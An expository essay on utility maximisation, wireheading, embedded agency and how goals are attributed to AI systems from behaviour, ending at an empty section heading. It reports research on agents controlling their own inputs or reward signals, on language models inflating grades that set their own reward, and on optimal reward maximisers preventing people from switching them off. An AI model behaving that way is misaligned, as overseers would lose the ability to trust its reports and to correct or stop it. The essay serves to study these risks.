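The first robot takes the stamp and the second takes the ten. The robot in the story takes the stamp however large the alternative. The philosophers then propose that refusing the alternative must give it "stampyness", and later "micro-stampyness", which it gets at the moment of choosing. They infer a utility function from the choice after seeing it, as Shah did deliberately for the twitching robot.

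Both robots compare numbers in memory, but the numbers are predictions of different things. The description "only maximises a number in memory" fits both robots, so it doesn't tell us which offer either will take.

Soares stipulates the outcome of the test, so his story shows only that a program of the first kind is possible. He reasons the same way about people. A mother who jumps in front of a car to save her child need not be doing it for a burst of pleasure at the moment she decides.

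### Two kinds of utility

A commenter on LessWrong took the opposing view by separating two things called utility. One is the utility that economists use to predict people, inaccurately in the commenter's view. The other is a mathematical function inside an agent that takes a description of the world as input. According to the commenter, this function refers to real objects only if a reader adds that meaning, so a capable enough program that maximises it will modify the function's inputs. This is usually called wireheading, after a 1954 experiment in which rats neglected food to send current through a wire to their brains' pleasure centres. The commenter added that nobody knows how to build a maximiser of the first kind of utility, and that one may be logically impossible for an agent that is part of the world, but gave no argument for the impossibility.

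The commenter is right that the utility function never receives an actual stamp, only a model's description of stamps. Whether wireheading follows depends on how the program evaluates an action that would corrupt the model. Suppose the robot can press a button that makes its model list a million stamps, whatever the inventory holds. If the program predicts the actual inventory after the press and applies its utility function to that prediction, pressing the button is worth nothing. If it instead predicts what the function will return when it runs tomorrow on the corrupted model, pressing the button is worth a million, so the program has a reason to press it.

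### The delusion box

In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, examined what idealised agents would do if they could control their own inputs. Their agents are modelled on AIXI, which considers every computable environment. A "delusion box" sits between the agent and the rest of the world and can replace any observation before it reaches the agent. With each action, the agent also sends the box a program that determines what the box will show. At first the box passes everything through unchanged.

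The four kinds of agent differ in their utility functions and in how they weigh the future:

| Agent | What its utility depends on | What it makes the box show |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in its latest observation | A constant reward of 1, the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Whether its observations show that it has reached a goal | The shortest series of observations that counts as reaching the goal |
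| Prediction-seeking | Whether it predicts its next observation | A sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | How many possible environments it has ruled out | It mostly leaves the box alone |

The reinforcement-learning agent doesn't need to be sure that the box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and let r be the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), since the reward can't exceed 1 in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box if P is above 1/(2 − r), which is two thirds when r is 0.5.

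The threshold can be far lower for the goal-seeking agent, because its utility halves with every step of delay. If the goal takes 10 steps of real work but the box can show a convincing series of observations in 3, the agent will use the box once P exceeds 2^(3−10), which is less than 1%.

The knowledge-seeking agent has the opposite incentive. It wrote the box's program, so it learns little from the box's output, but it can keep learning from the world outside. Ring and Orseau suggest that such an agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. But it would not suit someone who wants an agent to collect stamps, because it seeks knowledge instead.

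Ring and Orseau present these results as arguments, not full proofs, and the one about knowledge concerns an idealised agent that already knows its environment. The reasoning behind the first three is still clear, because those agents' utilities depend on their inputs, so an agent that controls its inputs controls its utility. A stamp robot whose utility was the number of stamps in its camera image would show its camera pictures of stamps. According to the wiki entry *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky had earlier made a similar argument that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel instead of doing what its users tried to train it to do.

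Ring and Orseau then allow the environment to rewrite the agent's code. In one simple case, the environment can only replace the code with a simple program that always sets the reward to 0. An agent using the box then gets a reward of 1 exactly when its code is intact, so the optimal reinforcement-learning agent behaves like an agent whose only task is to survive. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) extends the argument to an AI that could overwrite the memory location holding its reward. Its optimal policy would include preventing people from ever switching it off or stopping the tampering. These results concern optimal policies, and some researchers deny that training with rewards produces programs that seek reward as such.

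Trained agents sometimes tamper with their signals even when tampering isn't optimal. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) describes agents that could refill a signal representing their own satisfied needs. The researchers trained them with PPO, a common algorithm for learning by trial and error. They capped the reward agents could get from the signal, and solving the task was the optimal policy at every setting they checked. The agents still ended their episodes with their needs relieved and the task unsolved, and they did worse than agents with no such signal until the researchers added a modest penalty for refilling it. Unlike Ring and Orseau's agent, which wireheads because it maximises reward perfectly, these agents wireheaded because they failed to maximise it, so tampering alone is poor evidence that a program maximises anything.

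Language models can show a similar effect. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) reports experiments in which models graded their own work and gave inflated grades when the grades set their reward. The grading procedure was the same in every condition, which suggests that control over the reward helped cause the inflation.

### Utility over a learned model

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed a way to avoid the delusion box. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then computes utility from the state of the model:

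$$u(h)=\sum_{z}P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z)$$

Here h is the history of actions and observations, q is the learned model, and z is a possible history of the model's internal states. If the stamp robot's model assigns a 70% chance to its inventory holding 3 stamps and a 30% chance to it holding 2, the utility is 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 = 2.7. Putting a picture of a stamp in front of the camera doesn't change this number if the model attributes what the camera sees to a picture rather than a stamp.

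In one of Hibbard's two examples, an agent watches a switch on a display and scores 1 when it correctly guesses the switch's next position and 0 otherwise. The switch takes a random position every four steps and stays there in between. An agent that watches it can be right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, for an average of 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. The agent can also overwrite what the display shows. If utility depended on the displayed value, the agent could make the display match its guess and score 1 every time. But utility depends on the switch in the model, and an agent that overwrites its display loses track of the switch and averages only 0.5, so it leaves the display alone.

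The agent needs its observations in this example because the switch is partly random. Hibbard notes that in a fully predictable environment, an agent that has learned an accurate model gains nothing from further observation. It would then have no reason to protect or falsify its observations.

An agent might also escape by rewriting its utility function. Hibbard proves that it won't if it evaluates each rewrite by its current function and changes only for a strict improvement, and if the environment can't read or write its program. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises a similar 2016 result by Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter. Self-modification is harmless if the agent judges futures by its current utility function, but dangerous if the agent is "hedonistic", meaning it judges each future by the function it will have then. The two robots with the button differ in this way. Hibbard gives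 a human parallel in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013). He writes that he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict because he can foresee that he would stop valuing his health and his wife, and he values them now.

These results are enough to reject the claim that a program that computes utility over a model must corrupt its inputs. They aren't a general solution, and Hibbard acknowledges that he bases his case against self-delusion on two examples. Two years later Yampolskiy surveyed the proposals in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* and concluded that wireheading in sufficiently capable self-improving programs was still unsolved.

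### Which variable is the stamp?

A harder problem for Hibbard's approach is that the robot has to learn its model, so its designer must write the utility function before knowing what the model will contain. This doesn't matter for chess, because the designer can program the whole model in advance. For the physical world, Hibbard suggests writing a specification, such as a text description or a set of images, and having an algorithm match it to some structure in the learned model. His example is a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The program must find structures in its model that correspond to John Smith and to his health, and it may find none or several candidates.

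Suppose the designer of the stamp robot supplies photographs of stamps. The learned model might have one variable for the stamps in the inventory and another for the stamp-shaped patches on the camera image. If the two always matched during training, the training data doesn't favour either. A robot whose utility function depends on the patches will hold a photograph up to its own camera, which is the delusion box problem again. The camera is as much a part of the world as the inventory, so the utility function can refer to the wrong part of the world even when the model is perfectly accurate. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that defining a utility function over states doesn't guarantee that an agent won't wirehead. Hibbard's argument works if the function is independent of the agent's self-delusion, but some utility functions directly reward self-delusion.

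The designer can try to separate the candidates by training the robot with a covered lens, or with photographs in front of it. This rules out only the candidates the designer thought of. Another LessWrong commenter pointed out a less obvious difficulty, that agents like AIXI favour models for predicting observations correctly, not for getting utilities right. A model that treats perfect forgeries as stamps predicts every camera image as well as one that doesn't, but a collector would care about the difference.

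A learned model also may not have a variable for stamps. *Math for AI safety* raises a similar problem for models that researchers recover from an agent's behaviour. The recovered model has to use some set of variables, and it is an open question whether two models that make identical predictions can always be translated into each other. If they can't, a program could predict everything about the inventory in terms that don't match our concept of a stamp.

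The commenter who separated the two utilities was therefore partly right, because nothing in the utility function itself makes a variable refer to stamps. But a reader doesn't have to supply the reference either. Soares requires only that the robot's model correlate with the world. An experimenter can check this by changing the inventory and the camera image separately and seeing which one the variable follows. The answer may be different in situations nobody has tested.

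### Putting the agent inside the world

Most of these models give the agent a protection that no real robot has. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe AIXI as a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's view that the mind is separate from the physical world. Nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite AIXI's policy. They compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating him.

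A physical robot is part of the world it acts on. A technician, an overheating battery or the robot's own arm could alter its counter, its utility function or the chip that runs them. This supports Soares's first point, that the program has no protected inner region with the stamps on the outside. It also explains why the commenter's worry is natural, since the counter is one more object that the robot's actions can change.

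Treating the agent as separate can also lead to bad designs. Suppose one program makes a robot collect 10 stamps a day but ruins its battery after three days, while another stops to recharge and collects 6 a day. Over ten days, the first collects 30 stamps and the second 60. A designer who assumes that the program keeps running whatever happens to the robot will expect 100 stamps from the first and choose it.

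One can add mortality to AIXI without placing AIXI inside the world. In their work on utility functions for AIXI, Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which one action always earns a reward of 1, while the other earns 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction each time. If each reward counts half as much as the one before, always taking the safe action is worth 1 and always taking the risky one only 2/3. Some of AIXI's hypotheses stop making predictions after a finite time, and researchers have interpreted this as a chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that this tends to coincide with an actual chance of death.

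Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, abandon the separation altogether. They first move the agent's code and memory into the environment, where other things can change them, but leave an outside computer to run the code. They then remove the outside computer, so that the environment itself performs the agent's computations. The best agent is

$$\pi^* := \arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{\tilde l}}V(\pi_1),\qquad V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

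In this formula, $\pi_1$ is the agent's initial program, which may be at most $\tilde l$ bits long. Each later $\pi_t$ is what the relevant part of the world contains at time t, and $\rho$ gives the probability of each next state, given the earlier ones. The utility function u scores the history so far, and $\gamma_t$ determines how much that score counts. The formula has no separate actions or observations, only a sequence of world states. It doesn't need the time limit of bounded optimality, because the environment determines how much computing the agent gets done.

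Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off according to the state of their neighbours. The agent is a patch of cells, part of which is its "heart", and utility is 1 while the heart keeps its pattern. Moving patterns called gliders can destroy the heart. The best agent is the initial patch whose heart survives longest on average, which may require it to detect and avoid gliders. Orseau and Ring stress that the utility function need not be represented anywhere in that patch. The agent is best by a standard that its designers apply from outside. It is therefore a maximiser on the Platonic reading, but its mechanism remains an open question.

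This solves the stamp counter's problem in one sense. If u counts the stamps in the world, a program that fills its own counter and ignores stamps gets a low score, and a designer who could solve the equation would never choose it. But the designer would have to know $\rho$, the laws and circumstances of our universe, and Orseau and Ring admit that we greatly lack insight into it. The designer would also have to define a stamp for u, so the problem of reference remains, but for the designer instead of the robot. A heart in the Game of Life is an exact pattern of cells, but nobody can write down the arrangements of atoms that count as a stamp.

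Wyeth and Hutter doubt that Orseau and Ring's framework is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. Orseau and Ring observe that once the environment contains an agent's code, some environment can detect that agent and give it no reward while rewarding all others. Therefore, no reinforcement learner can do as well as every other in all environments, even in the long run.

More recently, Wyeth and Hutter studied "joint AIXI", an agent that assumes the same rules generate both its actions and its observations. They prove that if an adversary selects its actions, it can fail to learn even an environment that simply repeats each action back to it. They don't know whether joint AIXI would ever select such actions itself. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues also have agents predict their own actions along with everything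 else, mainly to explain how agents deal with others like themselves. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Two identical copies of such an agent can cooperate in this game, because each treats its own choice as evidence of what its copy will do.

The most useful result for the stamp robot comes from *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025), which represents an agent as a small machine simulated within a larger computation, such as the Game of Life. The paper proves that this machine, though part of the world, is equivalent to an ordinary agent facing a separate environment if the outside world can affect its internal state only through its inputs. The stamp robot meets this condition as long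 as the outside world reaches its memory only through its sensors, so it no longer does when someone opens the case and adds ten to the counter.

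## Attributing goals from behaviour alone

Someone who can't look inside the stamp robot has to judge its goals by what it does. Some philosophers think behaviour is enough, because having a goal is just behaving in ways that the goal would explain. If they are right, the complete table of gambles has the goal of getting points as much as the explicit maximiser does.

### Stones, thermostats and a Go program

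The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished several strategies for predicting what a system will do. Someone taking the physical stance works from the system's material and the laws of physics. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do whatever makes sense given them.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares the two stances on three cases. A falling stone follows a parabola, which is easier to predict from Newtonian physics than from a desire to reach the ground, since that desire doesn't explain the shape of the path. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, contains a network that can play at a high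 level without searching ahead. A mechanical description of this network is mostly a long list of weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is six words long. A weaker player can't use the shorter description to predict the network's next move, but can use it to predict who will win.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1979 that ascribing beliefs or wants to a machine is legitimate when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person (quoted in Lederman and Mahowald, 2024, *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*). It is useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. A thermostat can therefore have beliefs, but there is little point in saying so, because anyone can see how it works. Such ascriptions are most useful for machines whose workings are opaque.

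Interpretationism is a theory of what goals are, not just advice about when it helps to talk of them. On this view, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them explains its behaviour well. For Lederman and Mahowald, explaining well roughly means being sufficiently simpler than rival explanations, and accurate enough over a wide enough range of circumstances, including ones that never arise. Explaining an apple's fall by a desire to fall is no simpler than explaining it by gravity, and predicts less. Explaining why someone buys a coffee by their desire for it is far simpler than describing their cells, and predicts the purchase about as well. The definition doesn't specify how much simpler is sufficient, so the thermostat remains a borderline case.

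### A new name for Robespierre

Lederman and Mahowald apply this test to language models. On a rival view, a language model is a cultural technology that passes on what people have written, like a library or a printing press, and has no beliefs of its own. They defend this view for most of what models write, even new sentences, because the words can inherit their meaning from the training text. Names that the model has just made up are harder to explain on this view.

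ChatGPT was asked to pick a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and state true facts about them without revealing who it was. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, grew increasingly paranoid and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name appears to refer to Robespierre. Presumably nobody in the training text called him that, so the reference must come from something other than earlier uses of the name.

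Lederman and Mahowald consider the people who rated the model's answers during training, its developers, the user and the reader as possible sources, and find problems with each. For example, if a random text generator had produced the same prompt by chance, the answer would still seem to refer to Robespierre, although no user had meant anything. It is simpler to suppose that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. This hypothesis also predicts the model's answers to further questions. If someone asks when Starlight died, the model should say 1794.

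The evidence is thin, consisting of one conversation and a harder task (drawing a new picture out of keyboard characters and naming its parts) at which success is simply assumed. The conclusion is only that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should become more confident that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, as rabbits and spiders do.

An intention about one name in one conversation is also far from a lasting goal. Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained by the model promoting a goal. They find models' behaviour in games suggestive but the data inconclusive. One could test for stability in the Starlight conversation, where the user told ChatGPT never to reveal the real person. A desire to keep the secret is a good explanation if ChatGPT keeps it however the user words the question. But if it reveals the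 name when asked in French, a list of the wordings it responds to would predict its behaviour better.

### Block's table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that stores every sensible conversation of up to an hour, written out in advance by a large team. Each time a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches everything said so far and prints its next line. Its answers are as sensible as a person's. Block concluded that the machine has no intelligence of its own, and that any intelligence its answers show belongs to the people who wrote them. If he is right, interpretationism is false, because beliefs and desires explain the machine's answers as well as they explain a person's.

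One reply is that this table, like the one for chess, is too large to build. If a judge can choose among 1,000 sensible remarks at each turn, there are 10^81 possible conversations after 27 remarks. This supports attributing beliefs to things that talk sensibly, but it doesn't support the theory, which is meant to explain what beliefs are and should therefore hold for possible machines as well as actual ones.

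An interpretationist can also accept that the machine has beliefs. On this theory, even people have beliefs because of how they behave and would behave, regardless of their inner workings or conscious experience. Lederman and Mahowald grant that this may seem counterintuitive.

A better reply requires the explanation to work in a wider range of circumstances. Block's machine can produce no more replies once the hour is up. Editing one of its entries also changes only the reply stored there, as with the complete table of gambles, whereas a person who changes one belief will take the change into account on every topic where it matters. Someone who assumed that the machine had beliefs would therefore predict the effects of such edits badly, so this version of interpretationism can deny that it has them. But an interpretationist who gives this reply is relying on what happens when the machine's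 internals are altered, and is no longer judging by ordinary behaviour alone.

### Agents against devices

Interpretationism requires a comparison of explanations, and Orseau and colleagues turn that comparison into a calculation. Their observer sees only a system's inputs and outputs. A "device" is a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs. An "agent" is a utility function together with the assumption that the system usually takes the best action for it, with some rate of error. If the observer considers the two equally likely beforehand, Bayes's rule gives

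$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}$$

Here $M_g$ is the probability of the observed outputs averaged over all candidate agents, and $M_d$ is the same average over all candidate devices.

They try this in a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, where a triangle moves one cell at a time. Each candidate agent heads for one of the balloons. A candidate device's move depends on what is in the cell ahead (six possibilities) and on its last move (four), so it has a rule for each of 24 situations. There are 4^24 such sets of rules, or more than 10^14, including one that makes the triangle follow the walls.

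Imagine that the triangle is already moving right and takes ten more steps to the right through empty cells, towards a red balloon further along the row. For an agent that wants the red balloon, each of these steps is the only best one. If all error rates are equally likely beforehand, the chance of ten best steps in a row is 1/11. Red is one of four possible goals, so $M_g$ is at least 1/4 × 1/11 = 1/44. For devices, every way of dividing the probability among the four moves is equally likely beforehand, which makes the chance of ten identical moves in the same situation 1/286. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore at least

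$$\frac{1/44}{1/44+1/286}\approx 87\%$$

A clockwork toy that can only go right would get the same 87%. To tell it from an agent, an experimenter has to move the balloon behind it. If the triangle keeps going right, away from every balloon, the probability of the agent hypothesis soon falls to nearly zero. Orseau and colleagues report that some trajectories in their grid are classified as devices and others as agents. They also report that a triangle can switch target balloons and still count as an agent, provided it does so rarely.

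For systems in general, Orseau and colleagues suggest using all computer programs as the candidate devices and giving shorter programs more weight, as AIXI does. But some of these programs contain a planner. Any agent can then be rewritten as a device by adding the length of the planner to its program, and no amount of behaviour can favour the agent hypothesis by more than that fixed length. Penalising devices for their computing time weakens this limit, but the agent hypothesis is not penalised for its planning, so everything may start to look like an agent. They propose to compensate by penalising long utility functions more heavily. Whether a system counts as an agent thus depends partly on which penalties the observer chooses, which fits their description of the definition as relative.

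### A mouse measured in bits

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare the goal hypothesis with pure chance instead of with a device. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the amount by which "it is optimising this utility function" predicts a policy better than a blind guess does. For a policy $\pi$ and a utility function $u$,

$$\mathrm{MEG}(\pi,u)=\max_{\hat\pi\in C_u}\;\sum_{D}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\hat\pi(D\mid I_D)-\log\tfrac{1}{n_D}\right]$$

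- $D$ is a decision, $I_D$ is the information it depends on, and $n_D$ is the number of options. The last logarithm is the score of a blind guess.
- $\hat\pi$ is a predicted policy. For every level of expected utility that the system could reach, the set $C_u$ contains the most random policy that reaches it. The prediction then assumes nothing about the system except how well it does.
- $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ averages over what the system actually does, and the $\max$ picks the level of competence that predicts it best.

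For a single decision, the predicted policy is

$$\hat\pi(d\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta\,EU(d,s)}}{\sum_{d'}e^{\beta\,EU(d',s)}}$$

where $EU(d,s)$ is the expected utility of option $d$ in situation $s$. The number β represents competence. At 0 the prediction is a blind guess, and as β grows, the best option becomes nearly certain.

In their running example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, each equally often, and then goes left or right. Finding the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it −1. Measured in bits (using base-2 logarithms), a blind guess between the two directions scores −1. If the mouse always goes towards the cheese, the best prediction is that it always will, which scores log₂ 1 = 0, or 1 bit better than guessing. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction is 80%, which corresponds to a β of about 0.69. This scores 0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2,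 or about −0.72, which is 0.28 bits better than guessing.

| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Score of the best prediction | MEG in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0 | 1 |
| 80% | −0.72 | 0.28 |
| 50% | −1 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.72 | 0.28 |
| Never | 0 | 1 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the same score as one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how unlikely the result is to be an accident. They note that one could add a minus sign for systems that do worse than chance. They also prove that rescaling the utility function doesn't change the score, as it shouldn't if only the preferences matter. But the maximum score grows with the number of choices in the task. Ten left-or-right choices can yield up to 10 bits, so scores from short and long tasks aren't directly comparable.

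The goal is often unknown. A researcher can then choose some variables and search all utility functions of those variables for the one with the highest score. If the variables include the system's own actions, Shah's construction applies, and every policy without randomness gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend excluding actions from the variables. A language model's actions are its text, so scoring a model on the text it produces would reveal little about its goals.

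They tested the search in a small grid with a cliff along one edge, wind that sometimes blew the agent off course, and a goal region of one to four squares. With one goal square, the optimal policy scored 37.8 for the reward that defined the task (in natural logarithms, where 1 bit is about 0.69). With four, it scored 18.9, because more policies do well when the goal is easy, so success is weaker evidence that a policy is aiming at it. But the search found another utility function for which the four-square policy scored about 35. The optimal policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the task's own reward did. A researcher who didn't know the task would have inferred a narrower goal than the one the policy was optimal for.

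The measure also doesn't distinguish means from ends. If the mouse's movements affect its hunger only through the cheese, then by another of the paper's theorems the mouse must score at least as high for the goal of getting cheese as for the goal of relieving its hunger.

### Unwilling or unable

A mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time may not care much about cheese, or it may have a poor sense of smell. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises this problem for behavioural measures in general, since consistent failure may come from limited capability instead of the lack of a goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, deal with it by measuring the capability separately. They define

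$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{R_{\text{actual}}-R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{able}}-R_{\text{random}}}$$

Each $R$ is an average total reward. The system receives $R_{\text{actual}}$, random actions would receive $R_{\text{random}}$, and the best policy with the system's relevant capabilities would receive $R_{\text{able}}$. A score of 1 means that the system did as well as its capabilities allow, and a score of 0 means that it did only as well as random actions would.

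In one task, a language model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model may measure each as often as it likes, with a typical error of 10%. Two random blocks average 15 centimetres, and the tallest two average 17.5. Suppose a model measures well enough to average 17 but averages only 16.5. Its score is its gain over random choice divided by the gain its measuring would allow, or 1.5/2 = 0.75. Compared with a perfect builder, it would score 1.5/2.5 = 0.6, but part of that shortfall would come from poor measuring.

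Everitt and colleagues find the 17 by first recording the model's errors on a separate task, in which it only has to estimate one block's height. They then simulate a builder that makes the same errors and always picks the pair that seems tallest.

They tested eight models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most didn't make full use of their capabilities. On the tower task, even the best two, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, seemed to fall slightly short, though the shortfall was too small to be sure. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring the height was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once and built towers that weren't the best available. A prompt to "really go for it" improved Gemini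 2.0 Flash's results, but they still fell short of what it was capable of.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, and mostly also on a test of how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling. This is some evidence that the score reflects a lasting trait of a model, although all the tasks took place in the same toy world of blocks.

It is less clear that the trait is unwillingness. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained these models to keep their outputs short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. Such a model could be putting full effort into a different goal. A score of 1 doesn't prove that a system has an inner goal either, because a thermostat that keeps a room as close to the setting as its sensor and heater allow would score 1.

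### No cheese, a stone and two mice

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard argue that no measure can make goal-directedness an objective property, because a score only shows how well a formal model fits the system. Most of their examples are variations on the mouse, so readers can check them against the formulas.

Without the cheese, all routes are equally good, so wandering about looks the same as pursuing cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard object that any agent would then count as directed towards anything outside its influence. MEG avoids this result. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if nothing the mouse does affects its utility, the score is 0, because the only predicted policy is the blind guess. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so all mice tie. But a tie at 0 only means that the trial provided no evidence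 about the mouse, and an experimenter can get evidence by running a trial with the cheese present.

A stone that replaces the mouse also scores 0, because it has only one option and the logarithm of 1 is 0. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that the proof may apply to stones. They then replace the cheese with a black hole, which swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. The mouse again scores 0 if utility depends only on where it ends up. If the researcher includes the route among the variables, the mouse can score above 0, so this example does show that the result depends on a modelling choice.

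They suggest that the method of Everitt and colleagues could handle the stone and the black hole, because it takes limited abilities into account. As it stands, the method can't handle either, because the actual, random and best possible results are all the same and the formula divides zero by zero. The researcher needs an extra rule that gives such cases no score.

Attributing goals is harder when two mice are after the same cheese, because what is best for each depends on what the other will do. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the game-theoretic methods for handling this soon require too much computation. A researcher can still score one mouse by treating the other's policy as a fixed part of the environment, but the score is valid only against that rival. If a faster mouse always gets the cheese first, the slower one can't affect whether it eats, so it scores 0 for the goal of eating cheese,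 however eagerly it would run if alone.

The two mice might also count as a single agent. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* attributes agency to a group when we can predict its joint actions by treating them as rational and goal-directed. Its example is a learning program made of an actor and a critic. The critic learns to predict rewards accurately, and the actor learns to choose actions for which the critic predicts high rewards. The pair maximises reward, although neither part does so alone.

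The strongest objection concerns how finely to specify a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want any cheese, this cheese, cheese now or relief from hunger. If every trial uses cheddar, "cheese" and "cheddar" get the same score, but adding a second kind of cheese can separate them. Suppose half the trials use cheddar and half brie, and the mouse always goes to the cheddar but chooses at random when there is brie. It then goes towards cheese in 75% of trials, so "cheese" scores 0.19 bits. "Cheddar" predicts the cheddar trials perfectly and predicts random choices in the brie trials, so it scores an average of 0.5 bits. MEG can therefore distinguish two specifications if the trials include cases where they predict different behaviour. It still can't separate "cheddar" from "cheddar in this grid", and however many trials the researcher adds, some finer goal will remain untested.

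A score therefore depends on the variables, the trials and the list of candidate goals. It isn't in the eye of the beholder, though, because two researchers who agree on those three things will get the same number. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. Their stronger claim relies on Dennett, whose account allows several equally good interpretations of the same behaviour. Someone who thinks of a goal as an inner state can reply that the trials are imperfect evidence of it, and that a researcher should look inside the system.

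### Objections to looking inside

Rajcic and Søgaard don't think probes can identify a system's goals either. A probe is a small model trained to read a piece of information from a network's internal activity. Two systems can pursue the same goal through entirely different internal mechanisms, so a probe that recognises the goal in one may miss it in the other. A goal may also depend partly on facts outside the system. A mouse can search for cheese while representing it only as something yellow, just as an astronaut travelling to the Evening Star is travelling to Venus, whether or not she knows it.

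They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to identify a network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance, so Rajcic and Søgaard infer that networks don't encode their goals directly.

The experiment supports a weaker conclusion. The classifiers received the raw weights of many separately trained networks, whereas a probe normally reads the activity of one network while it works. The tasks involved sorting points into two groups, which has little to do with bringing about an outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard also allow that the fault may lie with the classifiers they chose. The point about different machinery is sound, but it only means that a researcher must recheck a probe before reusing it on another system. The yellow cheese example raises a more serious problem, the same problem of reference as the stamp robot's.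 To make progress on it, a researcher has to vary the world as well as read the network.

Rajcic and Søgaard's most interesting evidence comes from neuroscience. El-Gaby and colleagues found brain cells in mice that track the animal's progress through a task. Rajcic and Søgaard take this to mean that a mouse can reach a goal without representing it. If a trained network works the same way, a search for a stored goal will find nothing, even though the network scores highly on every behavioural measure. Rajcic and Søgaard prefer to observe systems in realistic simulations with several agents, which requires no assumption about inner goals. They admit that a simulation is informative only if it resembles the conditions the system will later meet.

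### What behaviour leaves open

Even a flawless record of behaviour fits many goals. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* notes that researchers who try to recover reward functions from behaviour have long known that it doesn't generally single one out. A mouse that always runs to the cheese might assign a utility of 1 to getting cheese and 0 to getting none, or it might assign 1 and 0.99. These utilities lead to different behaviour only when getting the cheese involves something unpleasant, such as crossing a stretch of floor that lowers the mouse's utility by 0.5. A mouse with the first set of utilities would cross the floor, while a mouse with the second would stay where it is.

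A behavioural score can also change with conditions. MacDermott and colleagues warn that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if different first moves lead them to spend their time in different parts of the environment. They suggest that a true goal, unlike a spurious one, would still predict behaviour in new conditions.

An observer may still be able to predict something about behaviour in new conditions. Suppose that in every trial so far the cheese lay under a lamp, and the mouse went there. It may be following the cheese or the lamp. In a new cage, the cheese lies under the lamp in 90% of trials and on the opposite side in the other 10%. If the mouse follows either one, it will reach the cheese in 90% to 100% of the new trials. Repeating the old trials a thousand times wouldn't narrow that range. If the lamp and cheese are always on opposite sides, the range is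 0% to 100%, so the old record doesn't help predict whether the mouse will eat.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on what an agent will do in environments where nobody has observed it. The paper presents these bounds as a theoretical limit on prediction from behavioural data alone. The derivation assumes that the agent's behaviour is guided by a world model, a representation of how the environment works. An observer can't infer this from the data, because a large enough lookup table could have produced the same behaviour without a world model. If the table has no row for a new environment, the observed behaviour doesn't limit what the agent will do there.

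## Experiments on the choices of language models

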